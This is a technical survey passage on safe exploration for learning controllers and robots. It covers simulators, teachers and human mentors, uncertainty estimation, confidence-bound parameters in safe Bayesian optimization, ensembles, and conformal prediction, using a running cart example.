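Every certified method so far starts from knowledge its controller didn't gain by experiment, such as a safe policy or a safe region. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, whose method explores on real hardware, calls prior knowledge "a crucial component for anticipating danger without learning through harmful trial-and-error".

The same is true of the cart. Its controller could certify a first push of 0.40 only because somebody had given it a prior that put b near 1. Without that prior, b might be 10, and a push of 0.1 might send the cart into the wall. Measuring b would resolve the uncertainty, but the controller has to push the cart to measure it.

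Some safety knowledge has to come from outside trial and error on the real machine, so a designer may as well get as much of it as possible from simulation and from people. A crash in a simulator damages nothing, and a person who already knows which actions are fatal can tell the controller. The controller would then use trial and error on the real machine only where the machine can recover from a mistake.

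### Two actions, one of them fatal

Suppose a machine has two buttons. One makes it run well forever, the other destroys it, and nothing indicates which is which. A learning algorithm presses the left button first with probability p, so it breaks the machine with probability p if the left button is fatal and 1 − p if the right one is. The algorithm has no data yet, so p is the same in both cases. The machine therefore breaks with probability at least a half in at least one of the two cases, however good the algorithm is and however much computing power it has.

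Pressing neither button is safe only if waiting is harmless, which also has to be known beforehand. A drone in flight, for example, will crash if it does nothing. Even when waiting is harmless, a machine that always waits never does its task.

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem. They find that theoretical work avoids it by giving the learner prior knowledge, letting it ask for help, or assuming it can recover from any error. The most familiar form of the last assumption is that the learner can be reset. A less obvious form is to compare the learner only with the best policy from its current position. A learner that has pressed the wrong button then counts as a success, because it could do no better from there.

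### Why trying everything ends in a trap

Even asymptotic optimality, a forgiving standard, is dangerous to aim for. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) study agents whose performance approaches the best possible from their current situation, in any environment that a computer program could describe. They prove that such an agent will be destroyed or incapacitated with probability 1, unless its true environment offers nearly perfect rewards forever.

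Suppose the agent has tried a risky manoeuvre 50 times and is about to stop. Its experience is consistent with a world in which the 51st attempt earns the maximum reward forever. The agent has to perform well in that world too, so it has to try again. The same argument applies after every further attempt, so the agent keeps trying whenever it has the opportunity. If each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving 5,000 attempts is below 1%.

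An exploring agent can avoid destruction only if it stops having opportunities to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call this incapacitation, because almost anything that can act in the real world can also destroy itself.

The theorem applies to the agent from *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019), which explores more when it expects to learn more. It doesn't apply to the GP methods, because they have no guarantee of doing well in every computable environment. A smooth kernel makes it implausible that the 51st push will behave completely differently from the first 50. The controller can stop exploring because of such prior assumptions, so whether it is safe to stop depends on them.

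An agent that maximises its average reward over everything it believes possible, as Feldbaum's dual controller does, can also stop exploring. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, one action always gives a reward of 0.5. Another gives 0 until some unknown time and 1 from then on, and the agent initially believes there is a 50% chance that this time never comes. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the second action once at the start raises the expected reward from 0.5 to about 0.59 per step. But if the agent tries it at step 100 and gets 0, it now believes there is a 99% chance that the time never comes, and another try is no longer worth the lost reward.

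This agent may never find the better action. Cohen and colleagues consider its behaviour reasonable, and that seems right. A designer who wants the agent to survive has to give up the guarantee that it will find the best policy in every possible world.

### Training across many simulators

Besides its own trials, a machine can learn from recordings of an existing controller, demonstrations, a simulator or a supervisor. Recordings cover only conditions in which the machine has already run. Demonstrations are similarly limited, because a learner that copies them imperfectly soon reaches states the demonstrator never visited. In DAgger, an established method, the expert also specifies what to do in those states.

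A simulator can cover any condition its designer thinks of, but its physics is never exactly right. Designers therefore train one policy on many versions of the simulator that differ in mass, friction and other properties. This method, called *domain randomization*, has become the standard way to move a policy from simulation to a robot.

Training across simulators can fail as a safety method because it averages the risk over them. Suppose the simulated carts have values of b drawn from the usual prior, and the constraint allows a 25% chance of hitting the wall. A push of 0.7 meets the constraint because it hits the wall about 20% of the time across the simulators, but if the real cart's b is 1.5, the chance is 69%.

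As, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *SPiDR*, correct for this with an upper bound on the real cost:

real cost ≤ average simulated cost + (ρ·L/(1 − ρ)) × average gap

The gap is the distance between the simulated and real distributions of the next state, averaged along the policy's simulated paths. L limits how fast the expected future cost can change from one state to another, and ρ is the discount factor.

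Nobody can measure the gap without data from the real system. SPiDR uses disagreement between simulators instead. At each step, it runs the same state and action through several randomised simulators, adds up the variances of their predictions, and charges the policy

cost + λ·(variance across simulators)

This is the uncertainty penalty from offline learning again, with simulators in place of neural networks.

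The researchers trained policies entirely in simulation and then tested them on hardware, with five trials per policy on a remote-controlled race car and ten on a Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot. SPiDR met the safety constraint on both machines. Plain domain randomization met it in simulation but violated it badly on the hardware. On the car, it also earned less reward because it often overshot the target. A competing robust method, run with its default settings, followed commands in only 12% of its trials on the Go1 and fell in the rest, while SPiDR completed every trial without falling.

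SPiDR also stayed within its constraints on all six simulated test tasks. On the three tasks where the team varied the number of simulators per estimate, eight were enough. This is strong evidence that the penalty helps, especially since the hardware comparison changed little else about the training.

The guarantee is harder to rely on. It holds if the penalty is at least as large as the true gap, but the right λ depends on quantities that can only be obtained from real data. As with an ensemble of networks, the penalty vanishes if every simulator has the same error. For example, simulated carts with different values of b would respond differently to a hard push, but none would predict gravel if the designer had left it out. A simulated race-car test is somewhat reassuring on this point. The training simulator lacked some effects present in the test environment, and SPiDR was the only method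 that stayed within the constraint.

### A teacher that resets the learner

Another option is to let the learner make mistakes but intervene before they do damage. Turchetta, Kolobov and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Curriculum Induction*, compare this to teaching a child to ride a bicycle, first with training wheels and later with a parent running behind. In their method, CISR, an automatic teacher has a fixed library of interventions. Each consists of a set of trigger states and a rule for moving the learner from a trigger state to a safe one.

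Safety requires that the learner be unable to reach an unsafe state without first entering a trigger state. The teacher doesn't need to know how to do the task or have a full model of the dynamics, but whoever designs the interventions does need to know which states are unsafe.

Unlike a safety filter, the teacher in CISR is eventually removed, so CISR limits how often the teacher may rescue the learner. If the allowed rates of rescues and failures add up to no more than the failure rate permitted once the teacher is gone, any policy that meets both limits is also safe without the teacher.

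The type of rescue affects learning too. One test used Frozen Lake, a grid world where the learner must reach a goal without falling into the water. When the teacher sent learners back to the start after every near miss, they never explored enough to reach the goal. When it moved them back a single step, they reached the goal but stopped improving, because they had learned to rely on being rescued. Starting with the single-step rescue and later switching to the full reset worked best. CISR found this sequence by teaching 30 learners in turn and adjusting its curriculum after each.

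The other test was a simulated Moon landing, with a narrow and a wide version of the zone where the learner could fly without triggering a rescue. Each row averages ten learners:

| Teaching | Failures during training | Successful landings afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| No teacher | 1,228.8 | 90.1% |
| Narrow zone only | 1.0 | 72.4% |
| Wide zone only | 3.4 | 81.4% |
| Narrow, then wide | 1.6 | 88.4% |

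The combined curriculum prevented nearly all the crashes and barely reduced final performance. It also worked for learners with noisy sensors, which averaged 2.95 failures in training instead of 1,651.9. A few failures remained because these interventions didn't fully meet the safety condition.

However, the lander's speed was set to zero after each rescue, which a real spacecraft can't do. Turchetta and colleagues point to aircraft stall prevention and collision avoidance as real systems that come close to guaranteeing safety. For machines without such systems, building the teacher could be harder than training the learner.

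### Human supervisors

The obvious teacher is a person. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) had a person watch a learner play Atari games for four hours and block its catastrophic actions. They then trained a second program to imitate the person's decisions, so the person could stop watching. When the catastrophes were simple, the scheme prevented all of them without affecting learning. An ordinary reinforcement learner failed to avoid them because it forgot what it had learned about them.

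Saunders and colleagues also estimated how much human labour their scheme would need in harder environments, and concluded that it wouldn't scale because the amount was infeasible.

According to *UniIntervene++* (2026), current robot-learning systems generally still rely on a human operator to monitor the robot, decide when to intervene and supply the correction. The paper's method trains an intervention agent alongside the robot's policy to take over these tasks, with the human as a backup.

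### How often a learner has to ask

Other researchers have tried to prove that a learner can rely on a person at first and gradually become independent. Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee that never explores by itself. The more it expects to learn from watching a mentor act for a while, the more likely it is to hand the mentor control.

The agent's initial beliefs contain a finite amount of uncertainty, so it can gain only a finite amount of information, and the probability that it hands control to the mentor falls to zero. By then it can predict how much reward the mentor's policy would earn. If its own policy earned less, it would detect this and change its policy. In the long run it therefore does at least as well as the mentor.

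Cohen and colleagues tested Mentee on a 10×10 grid, where each square had a 20% chance of containing a trap that gave a reward of −30 at every step from then on. The mentor knew where the traps were and otherwise moved at random. Mentee handed over control on about 7% of steps and earned more than the mentor, while three agents designed to become optimal in every environment explored until they fell into traps. Mentee's guarantee covers only its exploration, so it could still enter a trap while pursuing a reward it had predicted wrongly.

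In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) build the chance of avoiding catastrophe into the learner's objective. At each step, the learner sees a situation and either acts or asks a mentor, who reveals the action they would take. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, which the learner never observes. The product of these probabilities over a run is the chance of surviving it. The learner's regret is the mentor's chance of survival minus its own. The aim is for both this regret and the fraction of steps on which the learner asks for help to approach zero as runs get longer.

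The learner needs some way to apply an answer to new situations. Write x for the current situation and x′ for an earlier one in which the learner asked. The key assumption, *local generalization*, is

|safety at x of the mentor's action for x − safety at x of the mentor's action for x′| ≤ L·distance(x, x′)

so advice about a similar situation is nearly as good as advice about this one.

This isn't enough by itself. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the fraction of steps on which the learner asks a question shrinks to zero, the worst-case regret approaches 1, meaning the mentor survives and the learner almost certainly doesn't. Their proof divides the range of situations into many small sections, each with its own correct action. With a million steps, 10,000 sections, 1,000 questions and L = 1, for example, the learner has to guess in at least 9,000 sections. Each wrong guess lowers its chance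 of surviving that step by an average of 1 in 40,000. After about 450,000 wrong guesses, its overall chance of survival is about 1 in 77,000.

The problem becomes solvable if the mentor's policy comes from a known class of limited complexity, such as all rules of the form "brake when the gap is below some number", and if either the class is limited further or no adversary picks the situations one by one. The learner keeps a weight on each candidate policy and lowers the weights of those that contradict the mentor's answers. It asks the mentor at random now and then, which keeps the number of wrong actions small. It also asks before taking an action if the situation is far from every recorded one in which the mentor chose that action, which limits the damage from any single wrong action.

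The 2025 paper generalises this result. Over T steps, the number of questions is at most proportional to

T^((2n+1)/(2n+2))

where n is the number of variables that describe a situation. Ignoring constants, a million steps with one variable allow questions on about 3% of steps. With ten variables, the figure is 53%, and it would take 10⁴⁴ steps to get it down to 1%. The learner does become self-sufficient in theory, but not on any timescale that matters to a robot with many sensors.

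The paper's main theorem covers reward as well as survival. The learner's average reward approaches what the mentor would have earned from the same starting state, even without resets and with infinitely many possible states. Any reward lost by falling into a trap counts in full. Earlier guarantees of this kind assumed a finite number of states, so that the learner could eventually ask about every one. The new proof relies on the learner never seeing the survival probabilities, so its guarantee holds for every permitted set of them at once, including sets chosen to represent the chance of reaching particular states.

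All of this is relative to the mentor, so if the mentor eventually crashes, the learner may too. Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better to avoid applications that have no mentor who is almost always safe.

### What simulators and supervisors leave unresolved

Simulation adds no information about the real machine. A controller could push a million simulated carts, and the precision of its belief about the real b would still be 4. Real data would resolve the mismatch between simulator and machine. In the SPiDR paper, As and colleagues accept this. If no policy can satisfy the method's penalised constraint, they write, the remaining options are a better simulator or safe online learning, and a better simulator usually requires measurements too.

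But simulation can still supply a starting policy that is safe despite its mismatch with the real machine, as it did for SOOPER's race car. Later trials on the real machine can take place where mistakes do little damage. Cohen and colleagues compare this to how parents try to arrange things so that a child might break an arm but not a neck.

Human supervisors have trouble keeping up with fast machines. SBSRL's race car chose an action 60 times a second, so a million steps would take under five hours. Over that time, the bound from Plaut's team would allow about two questions a second, even with a single variable. A person couldn't answer that quickly, so a fast machine needs an automatic teacher or a program that imitates the supervisor. An imitation program, like the original learner, can make mistakes in unfamiliar situations.

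People also miss dangers. Cohen and colleagues argue that if a mentor can recognise risky actions as they come up, blocking them is better than Mentee's approach because blocking interferes less. In complex environments, however, a mentor may avoid some dangerous sequences of actions only because they are unfamiliar, and may not recognise them as dangerous. A supervisor who only blocks actions could then fail to stop a learner that invents such a sequence. Copying the mentor's exploration is safer in this case, though it limits what the learner can discover.

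Finally, machines change after deployment, so knowledge gained beforehand can go out of date. One reason Plaut and colleagues give for letting the learner keep the option of asking is that it may meet unfamiliar situations after deployment. This works if the change shows up in the learner's state. If a car's brakes wear out but its state records only position and speed, every situation still looks familiar, so under the distance rule the car doesn't ask. The theorem doesn't cover this case, because advice recorded when the brakes were new may no longer be safe in a situation that looks identical. The designer would have to include brake wear in the state, or schedule regular tests in a place where the car can fail to stop without hitting anything.

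## Whether the model knows what it does not know

A car controller whose state omits brake wear will treat a car with worn brakes as familiar. Most of the methods described so far have some version of this weakness, because they use the model's own estimate of its reducible uncertainty to decide when to explore, stop exploring, refuse an action or call in a backup. The controller will explore the wrong places if it treats noise as reducible uncertainty, and it will certify unsafe actions if its error bars are too narrow.

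### Whether "reducible" has a fixed meaning

The survey *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) follows standard usage in equating "epistemic" with "reducible". Structural engineers had already noticed that what counts as reducible depends on the modeler. In *Aleatory or epistemic?* (2009), Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen call an uncertainty epistemic if the modeler sees a way to reduce it by gathering data or refining the model, and aleatory otherwise.

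Suppose three-quarters of the cart's noise variance of 0.01 comes from a battery whose voltage varies from push to push. If the controller doesn't record the voltage, this variation is noise, and no number of pushes will reduce it. If someone fits a voltmeter and adds the reading to the state, the controller can learn to predict most of the variation, and the standard deviation of the noise falls from 0.10 to 0.05, even though the cart itself hasn't changed.

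The controller also has to learn the size of the noise. *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis* (Li, Valdebenito and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of wind loads on a building. The wind is random, but engineers estimate its statistics from historical records, so their model of the randomness is uncertain and improves with more data.

The distinction between reducible and irreducible uncertainty can still be useful. It is well defined once a designer has fixed the sensors and the type of model, but "irreducible" then means only irreducible with those sensors and that type of model.

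Whether uncertainty is reducible also depends on where the new data come from. Young (2026) proves this in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, with an example that translates easily to the cart. Suppose the cart has only run on tiles, and on carpet it is equally likely to roll freely or not move at all. Because pushes on tiles reveal nothing about carpet, the controller still has 1 bit of uncertainty about the carpet after a million of them, though one push on the carpet would remove it.

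The mutual-information formula counts this whole bit as epistemic. But more of the same data never reduces it, so it isn't epistemic if the word means "vanishes with more training data". Young therefore distinguishes ignorance that more of the same data would remove from ignorance that can only be removed with a different source of data.

A small amount of carpet data doesn't help much either. Suppose 1 push in 1,000 lands on carpet, and each carpet result has a 10% chance of being misleading. By Young's bound, at least a quarter of the original uncertainty about the carpet remains after 780 pushes. How much uncertainty can be reduced depends on whether the machine runs as usual or deliberately explores, so an operator can't use a single number for reducible uncertainty to choose between the two.

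*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) defines reducible uncertainty as the expected drop in uncertainty if a particular policy went on collecting data forever. It therefore depends on the policy, the learning method, and a loss function that specifies how bad each kind of mistake is. The loss function also determines how to measure uncertainty. Squared error leads to variance, and a logarithmic score for probabilistic predictions leads to entropy. For a cart that has to stop at a mark, variance is the natural choice.

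### What the entropy formula measures

Suppose a robot's gripper holds on to an object with some fixed but unknown probability. If the controller treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely, it predicts a 50% chance that the next grasp will hold, so the total uncertainty is 1 bit. The entropy formula attributes 0.72 bits of this to noise and only 0.28 to ignorance of the probability.

Now suppose the controller assigns probability 1/2 to the gripper always working and 1/2 to it never working. The total uncertainty is again 1 bit, but the formula now attributes all of it to ignorance.

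Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, object that a measure of ignorance should be highest when the learner knows nothing. They also argue that ignorance makes the noise estimate unreliable. The 0.72 bits is an average over everything the controller considers possible, while the gripper's real noise could be anywhere from 0 to 1 bit, so the controller can't tell whether its estimate is too high or too low.

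The formula works better as a guide to the next experiment. One grasp settles everything about the all-or-nothing gripper and reveals fairly little about the other. The formula's values, 1 bit and 0.28 bits, are exactly how much information one grasp provides on average about each. Bickford Smith and colleagues similarly found, in simple models where they could do the calculations exactly, that mutual information was a better estimate of what the next observation would reveal than of the long-run drop in uncertainty. In their active-learning tests, choosing data by mutual information also led to better predictions than choosing by total entropy, even though total entropy tended to be closer to the long-run drop.

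The requirements proposed by Wimmer's team can also be disputed. Two of them are that ignorance should be highest for the "anything is possible" belief and that it should rise when a belief spreads out without changing its average. But the all-or-nothing belief is a more spread-out version of "anything is possible", so these requirements contradict each other if the second requires a strict increase.

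*An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) switches to a variance formula on the grounds that it avoids the violations. For the gripper, however, this formula still scores complete ignorance lower than the all-or-nothing case, at 1/12 against 1/4. The paper also cites the more practical problem that existing estimators do barely better than chance once the data contain a non-trivial amount of noise.

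The entropy formula is still the standard one for choosing training data and detecting unfamiliar inputs, according to the survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026). It seems reasonable for ranking possible experiments, but it is much harder to defend as a measure of whether a controller knows enough to be safe. Its value can even rise as data accumulate, when it should fall. In one of Young's Gaussian-process tests, going from 2 to 32 measurements slightly raised the measured ignorance about a point outside the data, from 0.0115 to 0.0145 nats.

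### The noisy television

The best-known failure of curiosity in machine learning is the *noisy-TV problem*. An agent that earns a reward for observations it cannot predict explores a maze until it finds a television showing random static. It can never predict the next image, so it keeps earning the reward and never leaves the television.

The patch of gravel under the cart creates the same trap. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 on the smooth floor and 0.5 on the gravel, a controller whose reward is its squared prediction error will eventually average 0.01 per push on the smooth floor and 0.25 on the gravel, however much it learns.

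Separating reducible uncertainty from noise removes the incentive to prefer the gravel. With the usual prior for b, a push of 1 yields 2.35 bits of information about b on the smooth floor and 0.5 bits on gravel. Both values shrink with every push, so even a controller that starts on the gravel will eventually gain little by staying there.

This works only if the noise estimate is right. Suppose the controller uses a noise standard deviation of 0.1 everywhere. It then calculates that the first gravel push is worth 2.35 bits, nearly five times too much. It still leaves the gravel eventually, because a Gaussian process's uncertainty falls after every measurement, whatever the result. But after 25 pushes of 1 on the gravel, it calculates a standard deviation of 0.02 for b, about a fifth of the estimate's real error of about 0.10.

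The opposite mistake, labelling reducible uncertainty as noise, gets less attention. It removes the controller's incentive to explore and reduce that uncertainty. RAZER, which penalises noise and rewards reducible uncertainty, would avoid the places it should explore. The contamination that Wimmer's team describes makes this mistake most likely early on, when reducible uncertainty is highest.

### What happens when someone guesses B

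The safety proofs for Gaussian processes assume a limit, B, on the complexity of the true dynamics. The factor β, which widens the error bars, rises one for one with B, so setting B too large makes every error bar too wide. If B is too small, the true dynamics may lie outside the plausible set, and the safety proof no longer applies.

For the cart, B is simply the largest possible distance between b and its prior mean, in prior standard deviations. After one push of 0.5, with the estimate still at 1, the earlier choice of B = 2 limits the next push to 0.40. A more cautious choice of B = 10 would lower the limit to 0.23, while ignoring the theory and setting β to 2 would raise it to 0.58.

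With a squared-exponential kernel, B has no such simple meaning, and finite data can't reveal it. Suppose a function has a complexity of 2.5, and adding a bump 9.7 units high at a point where the function is zero raises its complexity to 10. If the nearest measurement is four length-scales away, the bump changes it by only about 0.003, which is too little to detect under noise of 0.1. A controller that relies on the smaller B could therefore run into the bump. Without further assumptions, data can put a lower bound on a function's complexity but not an upper bound.

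Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) report in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* that, as far as they know, every implementation of SafeOpt and its variants replaced the theoretical β with a rule of thumb, typically a constant of 2, 3 or 4. GoSafe, for example, used 3.

To see whether this matters, they generated 100 random functions with a complexity of exactly 10. For each one, they drew 10,000 data sets of 100 noisy measurements, all from one quarter of the function's range. With β = 2, the true function fell outside the error bars at one or more points in 27% of the data sets on average. This percentage varied widely between functions, with a standard deviation of 39 percentage points.

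They then ran SafeOpt with different settings, again with 10,000 runs on each of 100 functions. Their own method, LoSBO, is in the last row. Final performance measures how good the best setting found was, as a share of the best possible:

| Setting | Runs that never got started | Runs with a safety violation | Violations on the worst function | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 2 | 1.93% | 3.95% | 28.62% | 88.75% |
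| B = 2.5 (too low) | 3.16% | 0.859% | 13.38% | 88.76% |
| B = 10 (correct) | 30.40% | 0% | 0% | 82.45% |
| B = 20 (too high) | 68.34% | 0% | 0% | 76.69% |
| LoSBO | 0.018% | 0% | 0% | 90.90% |

In the row for B = 2.5, the average failure rate of 0.859% meets the target of at most 1%. However, the guarantee is supposed to hold for each function separately, and on the worst one the failure rate was 13 times the target. Somebody who tested the method on a range of machines could easily conclude from the average that it was safe, but an engineer with one machine has no way to know which function they have.

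Even with the correct B, nearly a third of the runs never began exploring, and this inaction is part of why the theory is safe here.

The kernel can also be wrong. When Fiedler and colleagues gave the GP a length-scale four times too long, so that it expected a much smoother function, safety violations occurred even with the right B. It is unclear how often, because they report violations in 12.57% of all runs but in only 943 of 10,000 (9.43%) for the worst function, and the overall rate can't be higher than the worst function's. Using the wrong type of kernel with the right length-scale made almost no difference to performance.

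### Estimating B, or doing without it

*Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) states that there is no known way to derive B from what engineers usually know. Several groups have tried to work around this problem.

One approach is to estimate B from data. *PACSBO* (2024) does this while the controller explores, and *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) goes further by proving a safety guarantee for an algorithm that deliberately overestimates B. Because a bump can hide between measurements, any such method needs an assumption that makes large surprises there unlikely, and its guarantee is only as reliable as that assumption.

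Rothfuss and colleagues proposed in 2022 to learn the prior from data on related tasks. If a factory has tested 50 similar carts, the spread of their responses is a better basis for the prior than an engineer's guess. This method replaces an assumption about complexity with an assumption that the new machine resembles the old ones. If all 50 carts were tested on smooth floors, the prior would be tight but quite wrong for a cart on carpet.

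LoSBO removes B from the safety rule. It keeps SafeOpt's expansion rule, including the limit L on how fast the margin can change, but replaces the model's lower confidence bound with the measured margin minus E, the largest possible noise. Suppose the cart stops 0.6 metres from the wall after a push of 0.4, E is 0.2, L is 2, and the required margin is 0.2 metres. Then every push up to 0.5 is safe. The Gaussian process only chooses which safe setting to try next, so a bad model slows the search but can't cause a violation.

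L is just a limit on sensitivity, so an engineer can reasonably be expected to know something about it. But *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* points out that L and the noise limit are unknown too, and that estimating L is about as hard as estimating B. LoSBO's perfect safety record doesn't answer this objection, because the researchers calculated L from the true function and added 10%. The experiment gave LoSBO a valid limit, so in effect it only confirmed the proof. LoSBO also isn't guaranteed to explore well, though it did in the tests.

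*Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (2023) lets the user choose a tolerable rate of safety violations instead of requiring zero, and adjusts the error bars from experience to meet that rate. A nonzero rate is acceptable if a violation means a rejected batch of chemicals, but less so if it means a broken robot.

### Ensembles far from their data

No theorem guarantees the uncertainty estimates of neural-network ensembles, so there is no B to guess. The practical versions of ActSafe, SBSRL and SOOPER all rely on the networks' predictions differing where they lack data, but the predictions may not differ by the right amount.

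Young works out the answer for a simple case, in which each ensemble member is a linear model with more parameters than data points. Training adjusts the parameters only in the directions that the data pin down. In the other directions, they keep their random starting values. At a new input, the variance between the members is therefore

(scale of the starting values)² × (how far the input points in unexplored directions)²

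The correct Bayesian variance has the same form, but uses the real spread of plausible parameters instead of the scale of the starting values. If the starting values are half as spread out as they should be, the ensemble's variance is a quarter of the correct value. The programmer usually picks that scale to make training run smoothly, so it is unrelated to the machine. Ensembles of 256 members matched the formula with a median error of 1.9%.

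Young's conclusion that disagreement reflects the training procedure rather than ignorance seems a little too harsh for this case. The factor for unexplored directions is the same in both formulas, so if the Bayesian prior treats all directions alike, the ensemble still ranks inputs correctly by uncertainty and gets only the scale wrong. Safety requires the correct scale, but exploration mostly requires the ranking, which could explain why ensembles have been so useful for exploration.

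Disagreement between networks can be an even more misleading measure of uncertainty when training gives them all the same compromise answer. In another of Young's tests, eight small networks had to predict an outcome that depended on a hidden fact, as with the carpet. The best available prediction was 50/50, and every network learned it. Their disagreement fell from 0.231 to 0.00035 nats during training, while the real reducible uncertainty stayed at 0.368 nats. This result applies most directly to networks trained across many tasks, and less to an ensemble trained on one machine's data. All these tests used synthetic problems, and none involved control.

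Larger networks may have the same problem. *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) describes earlier work in which estimated reducible uncertainty shrank as the models grew, even when training data were scarce.

Having only five networks is also a problem, even if each is a fair draw from the set of models the data allow. In that case the real machine is like a sixth draw, so for any given policy it has a 1/6 chance of having the highest cost of the six. A policy that just meets its budget under the worst of the five networks therefore has about a 17% chance of exceeding it in reality. The search for a good policy raises this chance, because it favours policies whose danger all five networks happen to underestimate.

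The standard repair is *recalibration*. A programmer sets aside some recorded transitions, checks how often the outcomes fall within the error bars, and multiplies all the bars by whatever factor gives the right frequency. This fixes a wrong scale, such as the one from the starting values, as long as the same factor applies everywhere. It can't fix networks that agree on the wrong answer, because their error bars have zero width, which multiplying doesn't change. The held-out transitions come from places the machine has already been, so they don't test the error bars elsewhere. Young notes that a model with the carpet problem passes every calibration check, since "50/50" is the correct frequency.

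However, the ensembles did work on real race cars, and Eisele's team found accurate predictions well beyond the region where its networks agreed. Disagreement between networks clearly carries some information about error. But nobody has shown that the amount of disagreement reliably measures error where a controller has no data, which is the only place the controller needs it.

### When the machine changes

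Almost all the guarantees assume that the dynamics are fixed. Real machines wear out, carry different loads and get new batteries.

Suppose the cart's controller has recorded 400 pushes of 0.5 and estimates b at 1. The precision of that estimate is 4 + 25 × 400 = 10,004, so its standard deviation is 0.01, and the two-standard-deviation rule certifies a push of 0.78. Removing a heavy box from the cart then raises b to 1.2. The controller still calculates a 2% chance that its certified push will hit the wall, but the real chance is about 28%.

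New data correct this very slowly. After another 100 pushes of 0.5, the estimate has moved only to 1.04, because the 400 old measurements still outweigh the new ones. Meanwhile, the calculated standard deviation has fallen to 0.009, even though the true value is 18 of those standard deviations away from the estimate.

The usual remedy is to have the controller gradually forget old data. If it multiplies its old precision by 0.9 before adding the information from each new push of 0.5, the estimate reaches 1.18 after 20 pushes. But the precision then never rises above 250, so the standard deviation stays above 0.06, and the certified limit stays below about 0.71 while the estimate is 1. The controller permanently gives up some performance so that it can notice changes.

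Proofs that exploration ends, such as those for SBSRL and SageDynX, assume there is a finite amount to learn. A machine that keeps changing keeps producing new things to learn, so its controller can never stop experimenting, and some of the experiments will always be a little risky.

### Calibrating from recent mistakes

*Conformal prediction* takes a different approach. It ignores what the model calculates about its own uncertainty and measures how wrong the predictions have been.

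Suppose a controller has recorded 99 prediction errors and needs an error bar that fails at most 2% of the time. It can set the bar at the 98th smallest error. If the next error comes from the same conditions as the others, it is equally likely to have any rank among the 100, so it exceeds the bar with a probability of at most 2%. This holds however bad the model is, although larger errors make the bar wider.

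A learning controller constantly violates the requirement of "the same conditions", which statisticians call *exchangeability*. Data are exchangeable if shuffling their order would not change their joint probability. As the controller's policy changes, it visits new states, and each visit also changes the model.

Gibbs and Candès introduced an adaptive version in 2021. After each step k, it updates the failure rate α_k that it uses to set the next error bar:

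α_(k+1) = α_k + g·(α − miss_k)

Here α is the target rate, g is a step size, and miss_k is 1 if the last error exceeded its bar and 0 otherwise. A miss lowers α_k, which widens the next bar, and a success narrows the next bar slightly.

Adding this up over T steps gives

average miss rate = α + (α_1 − α_(T+1)) / (g·T)

The bar becomes infinitely wide and can't miss if α_k falls below 0, and it vanishes and always misses if α_k rises above 1. So α_k can't move far outside the range 0 to 1, and the average miss rate stays within (1 + g)/(g·T) of the target. With g = 0.05 and T = 1,000 steps, this bound is 2.1 percentage points.

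The calculation does not depend on where the data came from. It therefore holds even when the policy generates its own data and the machine changes along the way, which the GP theorems do not guarantee.

However, it guarantees only an average miss rate. With a target of 2%, all 20 misses in 1,000 steps could come in a row, when the cart first rolls onto carpet. If a controller sits still 98% of the time, its error bars could miss every time it moves. The guarantee also requires the controller to accept an infinitely wide error bar now and then. No action can be certified as safe at such a moment, so the controller needs a backup policy.

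Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Certifiable Safe Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Control-Affine Dynamics Approximation*, use the adaptive method in a safety filter. "Control-affine" means that the action enters the dynamics linearly, as the cart's push does, which makes the filter's calculation fast. A function h is positive in the safe region and negative outside it. In the experiments, the filter permits an action only if

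predicted next h ≥ 0.3 × current h + S

where S is the conformal error bar. Without S, the rule would keep an exactly known system inside the safe region.

The researchers gave the controller wrong physical parameters, such as a cart mass of 1.5 instead of 1.0, and let it learn the difference over 100 simulated runs. On a cart-pole task, the filter without S kept 19% of the runs safe throughout training, and the filter with S kept all of them safe. On a simulated drone with wind, the figures were 0% without S and 98% with it.

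These differences are large, and the comparison isolates the effect of the error bar well. The theory is weaker than the results. Zhou and colleagues claim a safety probability of at least 98% at each step, but they derive this from ordinary conformal prediction, which requires exchangeable data, and they note that online learning easily breaks this condition. The adaptive method guarantees only a long-run average.

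Even if the 98% figure for each step were valid, it wouldn't explain the results. If each step independently had a 2% chance of a violation, only 13% of 100-step episodes would be free of violations. Far more of the simulated runs were, probably because a prediction can be off by more than its error bar without the system leaving the safe region. S is also the same for every action the filter considers, so a familiar action gets the same allowance for error as one the controller has never tried. The researchers leave tests on physical robots to future work.

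### What misplaced confidence does to each position

An information-seeking controller tolerates error bars of the wrong scale fairly well. If every bar is half its proper width, OPAX still chooses the hardest push for the cart, because the ranking of experiments is the same. Bars close to zero do more damage, because H-UCRL's imaginary motors then have no effect and the method becomes the greedy planner that left the pendulum hanging.

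Inaccurate error bars hardly affect certainty-equivalent control, because it never uses them. It depends on the accuracy of the estimate, which a little input noise keeps improving. But if the model leaves something out, such as the snapped drive belt, the estimate can stay wrong indefinitely.

When a controller is penalized for model uncertainty, halving the uncertainty estimate has the same effect as halving the penalty weight. Halving that weight made the policies for the four-legged robot ANYmal D fail.

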